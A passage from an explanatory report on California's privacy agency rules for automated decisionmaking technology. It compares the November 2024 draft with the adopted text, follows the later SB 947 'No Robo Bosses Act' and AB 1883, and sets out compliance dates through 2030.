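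The 90 percent estimate also seems to apply only to the ADMT rules. Staff told the board that removing behavioral advertising had caused a large reduction, "which we think is 10%", and that this explained the 83 percent saving. A 10 percent reduction could not produce a saving that large, so staff almost certainly meant that 10 percent of the businesses would still be covered. Businesses no longer covered by the ADMT rules could still have to do risk assessments or cybersecurity audits, and would still have to follow the rest of the CCPA.

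Staff attributed the drop to advertising and did not mention the narrower definition of ADMT. The original estimate had assumed the rules would cover a very large number of businesses because so many advertise to their own customers. The 90 percent figure is therefore little help in estimating how many employers or lenders could now avoid the rules by putting a person in charge of the decision, the outcome the unions and privacy groups feared most. Worthe said he had heard Urban's voice change when staff gave the 10 percent figure. He himself was comfortable with the figure because he wanted to get the rules started without overwhelming businesses or the agency.

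The savings on cybersecurity audits came partly from simplifying the audits, which staff expected to reduce preparation time by 25 percent, and from giving businesses several years to phase them in. The agency's economists had also originally assumed that between 10 and 50 percent of firms, depending on size, already used a security framework. Staff now thought that all firms should be using one, because the CCPA already required reasonable security. This change lowered the estimated cost of the new rules, but it would not have saved money for a business that had yet to adopt a framework.

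## The adopted rules and their consequences, July 2025 to December 2026

The board adopted the rules on July 24, 2025. The transcript from the California Privacy Protection Agency (2025) lists all five members as present, and the law firm Lowenstein Sandler reported that the vote was unanimous. The board received hundreds of comments after it narrowed the draft, but the final text was largely the same as the May version, according to the IAPP.

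Mactaggart, who had criticized the rules since 2023, urged his colleagues to move ahead, saying that "nothing is written in stone" and that the board could revisit anything unworkable. Tom Kemp, the executive director, said California would set the "gold standard" even after the recent changes. He also told the board that the agency had been among the first government bodies to oppose a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws, which the US Senate had voted down.

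The agency sent the package to the California Office of Administrative Law on August 8. The office approved it on September 22, according to its *Notice of Approval of Regulatory Action* (2025).

Neither side got everything it wanted, but business came closer. The text changed so little after May that the final version did not address the Electronic Privacy Information Center's complaint that each version was weaker than the last. In February, CalChamber (2025) had asked the agency to limit opt-outs to significant decisions "made without human involvement", and the adopted definition of ADMT uses almost the same words. But CalChamber did not get full discretion to decide what human involvement means.

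### The draft and the adopted text compared

The table compares the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024), which opened formal rulemaking, with the agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026), the version now in force.

| Subject | November 2024 draft | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of ADMT | Technology that executes a decision, replaces human decisionmaking or "substantially facilitates" it | Technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decisionmaking |
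| Human involvement | Software still counted if a person used its output as a key factor | Software does not count if a person understands its output, analyzes it along with other relevant information and can change the decision |
| Significant decisions | Financial services, housing, insurance, education, criminal justice, work, health care, essential goods | Financial services, housing, education, work, health care |
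| Behavioral advertising | Profiling people for ads required a risk assessment, even if a company used only its own customer data | Profiling people for ads requires nothing by itself |
| AI training | Risk assessment if the system could make significant decisions, identify or physically profile people, produce deepfakes or run generative models | Risk assessment if the business intends the system for significant decisions, facial or emotion recognition, or similar uses |
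| Other risk assessments | Selling or sharing personal information, handling sensitive information, monitoring workers, students or public places | Selling or sharing personal information, handling sensitive information, inferring traits from monitoring workers or students, or from a person's presence in a sensitive place such as a clinic |

The test for human involvement partly addresses Swati Chintala's worry about token reviews. A doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a claim may understand the software and have the power to overrule it, but could hardly have analyzed its output. However, each business judges its own reviewers. If it decides that they meet the test, it doesn't have to send a notice, and the people affected may never learn that software was involved. The unions' March 2024 warning about a loophole therefore still applies, though companies would now argue about the quality of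 the review rather than the importance of the score. A reviewer who studied every score carefully and then followed all of them would also seem to pass.

The agency also settled the questions the board had left open in April. Assigning work is now a significant decision only for employees, so the ADMT rules don't cover software that assigns rides to independent drivers. They still cover software that sets those drivers' pay, and apparently software that ends their contracts, if no qualified person is involved. Ending contracts was close to Urban's main concern.

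The agency kept risk assessments for workplace monitoring but dropped the March 2024 draft's requirement that employers who systematically monitored their staff give them notice and, in some cases, an opt-out. An employer that uses keystroke logs to judge productivity now has to assess the risks, but the ADMT duties begin only if software makes a significant decision without a qualified person. The agency also removed the draft's example of a grocery chain tracking shoppers through their phones' Wi-Fi signals. Monitoring in public places is now grounds for an assessment only if the business infers things about people from their presence in a sensitive place, a category that includes hospitals, food pantries, union offices and places of worship but not ordinary shops.

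Removing the phrase "artificial intelligence" probably mattered less than Johnson's May 2025 report might suggest. In its written responses, the California Privacy Protection Agency disagreed with a commenter who feared that companies would describe their algorithms as AI to escape the rules, because the definition of ADMT includes any technology that processes personal information and replaces human decisionmaking. That seems right, since a chatbot that rejects loan applications on its own is covered whatever the lender calls it. The greater loss of protection was in training, where a company no longer needs a risk assessment just because it uses personal information to train a generative model. It may still need one if it lets customers use that model to make significant decisions without human involvement.

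The assessments also became less demanding. The draft would have made businesses record whether they had evaluated their ADMT for accuracy and discrimination, and what they were doing to keep its data reliable. The adopted text mentions policies to prevent discrimination only as an example of a safeguard that a business may consider. The March 2024 draft barred a business from going ahead if the privacy risks outweighed the benefits. The final version describes restricting or prohibiting such uses as the "goal" of an assessment, so it is less clear what happens if a business finds that the risks are greater and proceeds anyway.

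### Whether advertising is still regulated

Johnson's report that the board had removed behavioral advertising is accurate for the ADMT rules but not for the whole package. As agency attorneys had said in April, selling or sharing personal information still requires a risk assessment. The CCPA defines "sharing" as passing personal information to another company for cross-context behavioral advertising.

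Both texts illustrate this with a budgeting app that uses people's financial information to show them ads for payday loans on other websites. Under the draft, the app's owner needed a risk assessment both because it profiled people for ads and because it shared their information. The agency deleted the profiling reason but kept the example, so the owner still needs an assessment because it shares information. It might not need one if it showed the ads only inside its own app and shared nothing. Bloomberg Government's *California’s ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape* describes the change more precisely, saying that businesses no longer have these duties "just for profiling" someone for behavioral advertising.

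### The job interview under both texts

In March 2024, Johnson explained the rules with the example of an employer that uses AI to predict a candidate's emotional state during an interview. A recruiter at such an employer might look at the prediction before deciding whom to hire.

The November 2024 draft covered this use of an emotion score if the score was a key factor in the recruiter's decision. It also counted profiling as automated decisionmaking technology in its own right, so the employer might not have avoided the rules by calling the score a minor factor. One of the draft's examples of when a business needed a risk assessment was almost identical to Johnson's example, and it included no condition about human involvement.

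Under the adopted text, the software isn't ADMT if the recruiter knows how to interpret the score, weighs it against everything else they know about the candidate and has the authority to ignore it. The candidate then gets no pre-use notice, opt-out or right to an explanation under the ADMT rules. If the recruiter doesn't understand the score, or simply follows it, the employer has the same duties as if there were no recruiter.

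Even if a qualified recruiter makes the final decision, the employer would probably have to do a risk assessment. It needs one if it uses automated processing to infer a job applicant's mental health, predispositions or behavior from systematic observation. The list of traits doesn't mention emotions, but systematic observation includes video recording and technology that profiles people by their faces or voices. An employer could argue that one short interview isn't "regular or continuous" observation. The candidate would not normally see the assessment.

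Both the 2023 draft and the adopted rules cover software that decides whom to hire without a recruiter. The agency kept its interview example but rewrote it so that the employer uses emotion recognition "without human involvement". The employer must do a risk assessment, notify candidates beforehand and explain the decision to those who ask. The explanation no longer has to include the range of possible results, which the 2023 draft would have required.

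The employer can still refuse to let the candidate opt out if it offers an appeal to a qualified person who can overturn the decision. It can also refuse if it uses the software only to assess the candidate's ability to do the job, and the software works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. The similar exception in the March 2024 draft required the employer to have tested the software and put safeguards in place. The new exception doesn't explicitly require testing, but it does require the software to work, so an employer that couldn't show that a candidate's facial expressions predict job performance would struggle to rely on it.

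Johnson said that a candidate could opt out of this kind of interview. That was already doubtful in 2024 and is less accurate now, because having a qualified recruiter puts the whole interview outside the ADMT rules.

### Newsom's veto and the law that followed

In October 2025, a few weeks after the state approved the rules, Newsom cited them in vetoing a broader bill. Senate Bill 7, by State Senator Jerry McNerney, would have made employers notify workers in advance about automated systems that could affect their working conditions. HR Dive reported that Newsom shared McNerney's concern but objected to "unfocused notification requirements" that would apply even to innocuous tools. He also thought the bill's restrictions might take away a useful way to reward good employees, and suggested that the agency's forthcoming rules would address other parts of the problem.

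This was a weak reason to wait. Businesses did not have to comply with the ADMT rules until 2027, so nobody could yet know how well the rules worked. The rules also required notice only when software made a significant decision without a qualified person, a limit consistent with what Newsom had supported in his April letter. Also in April, Philip Laird had told the board that a narrower rule would leave the legislature room to go further, but when the legislature tried to, Newsom cited the agency's rules.

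McNerney returned in 2026 with Senate Bill 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act". *Newsom Sticks It to Trump, Signs ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that he removed the advance notice and the protections for gig workers, which Uber and Lyft had opposed. Newsom signed the bill on September 30, and Johnson covered the signing that day in *On AI, Newsom gives labor only some of what it demanded* (2026).

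The law bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to fire or discipline someone. If the system is the primary basis for the decision, a person must review it and support it with other evidence, such as a manager's evaluation or the employee's work. The employer must also give the worker written notice, information about the data used and the name of someone who can explain the decision. These duties start in July 2027. McNerney's state Senate office lists the labor commissioner, the attorney general and local prosecutors as the enforcers, but not the privacy agency.

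*Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), by the law firm CDF Labor Law, described SB 947's requirements as an additional layer on top of existing regulations. The difference is clearest when a manager fires someone mainly because of a software score. If the manager understands the score and analyzes it properly, the agency's ADMT rules don't apply, but SB 947 does, so the worker learns that software was the main basis for the decision. For firing and discipline, the legislature has restored some of the coverage that the agency gave up when it dropped "substantially facilitates". According to the law firm Fisher Phillips (2026), the bill as introduced defined an automated system as one that makes a decision or "facilitates human decision making". The agency's 2023 draft used nearly the same wording.

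But SB 947 is much narrower in other ways. It doesn't cover hiring, pay or promotion, which remain subject to the agency's rules if no qualified person is involved. It also doesn't cover independent contractors, so only the agency's rules apply to them.

Johnson again described how a bill was weakened before its approval. An early version of his story, published by Lost Coast Outpost as *On AI, Newsom Gives Labor Only Some of What It Demanded* (2026), reported that SB 947 had lost an appeals process, workers' right to sue and its coverage of contractors. Lorena Gonzalez, president of the California Labor Federation, told him that "it should be a stronger bill". CalChamber opposed the bill over compliance costs and potential penalties, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026).

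Johnson wrote that enacting the labor bills might also improve Newsom's odds in his expected run for president. Union leaders had said his decisions on their eight AI bills would affect their support, and he signed only some of the bills. One of the bills missing from his announcement would have protected health care workers who refuse to follow an AI recommendation. Bruno O'Neal of the California Nurses Association had described that problem to the privacy board in March 2024. Newsom did sign a bill that gives licensed health professionals, not AI, the final say over patient care.

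He also signed Assembly Bill 1883, which Johnson said prohibits employers from predicting a worker's emotional state. The law goes further than the agency's rules, which let employers use emotion recognition if they meet the conditions. It would help the candidate in Johnson's interview example only if it treats job applicants as workers.

### What applies now and what starts in 2027

The California Privacy Protection Agency's rules have been in force since January 1, 2026, but most of the duties for automated decisionmaking technology have not started. The dates come from the adopted text and the agency's announcement of state approval, *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025). The July 2027 date is for SB 947, a separate law.

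| Date | What businesses must do |
|---|---|
| January 1, 2026 | Complete a risk assessment before starting any new use of personal information that requires one |
| January 1, 2027 | Provide notices, opt-outs or appeals, and explanations for ADMT used in significant decisions |
| July 2027 | Follow SB 947 when firing or disciplining employees |
| December 31, 2027 | Finish risk assessments for uses that began before 2026 and are still going on |
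| April 1, 2028 | Send the agency a summary of risk assessments from 2026 and 2027; certify the first cybersecurity audits at businesses with revenue above $100 million |
| April 1, 2029 | Certify the first audits at businesses with revenue of $50 million to $100 million |
| April 1, 2030 | Certify the first audits at smaller businesses that must do them |

In December 2026, an employer must assess the risks before it starts using software that chooses hires on its own. It doesn't have to tell candidates about the software or let them opt out until January 1, 2027. An employer that has used the same software since 2025 has another year to finish its risk assessment, but has the same January deadline for notices.

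The summaries due in 2028 will show how many assessments a business did and what kinds of information they covered. An executive must vouch for them under penalty of perjury. They won't include the business's reasoning about risks and benefits, but the agency or the attorney general can demand the full reports at any time, and the business must hand them over within 30 days. If a company claims its recruiters are properly involved, such a demand may be the agency's best chance to see how the software is used, provided the company did an assessment at all.
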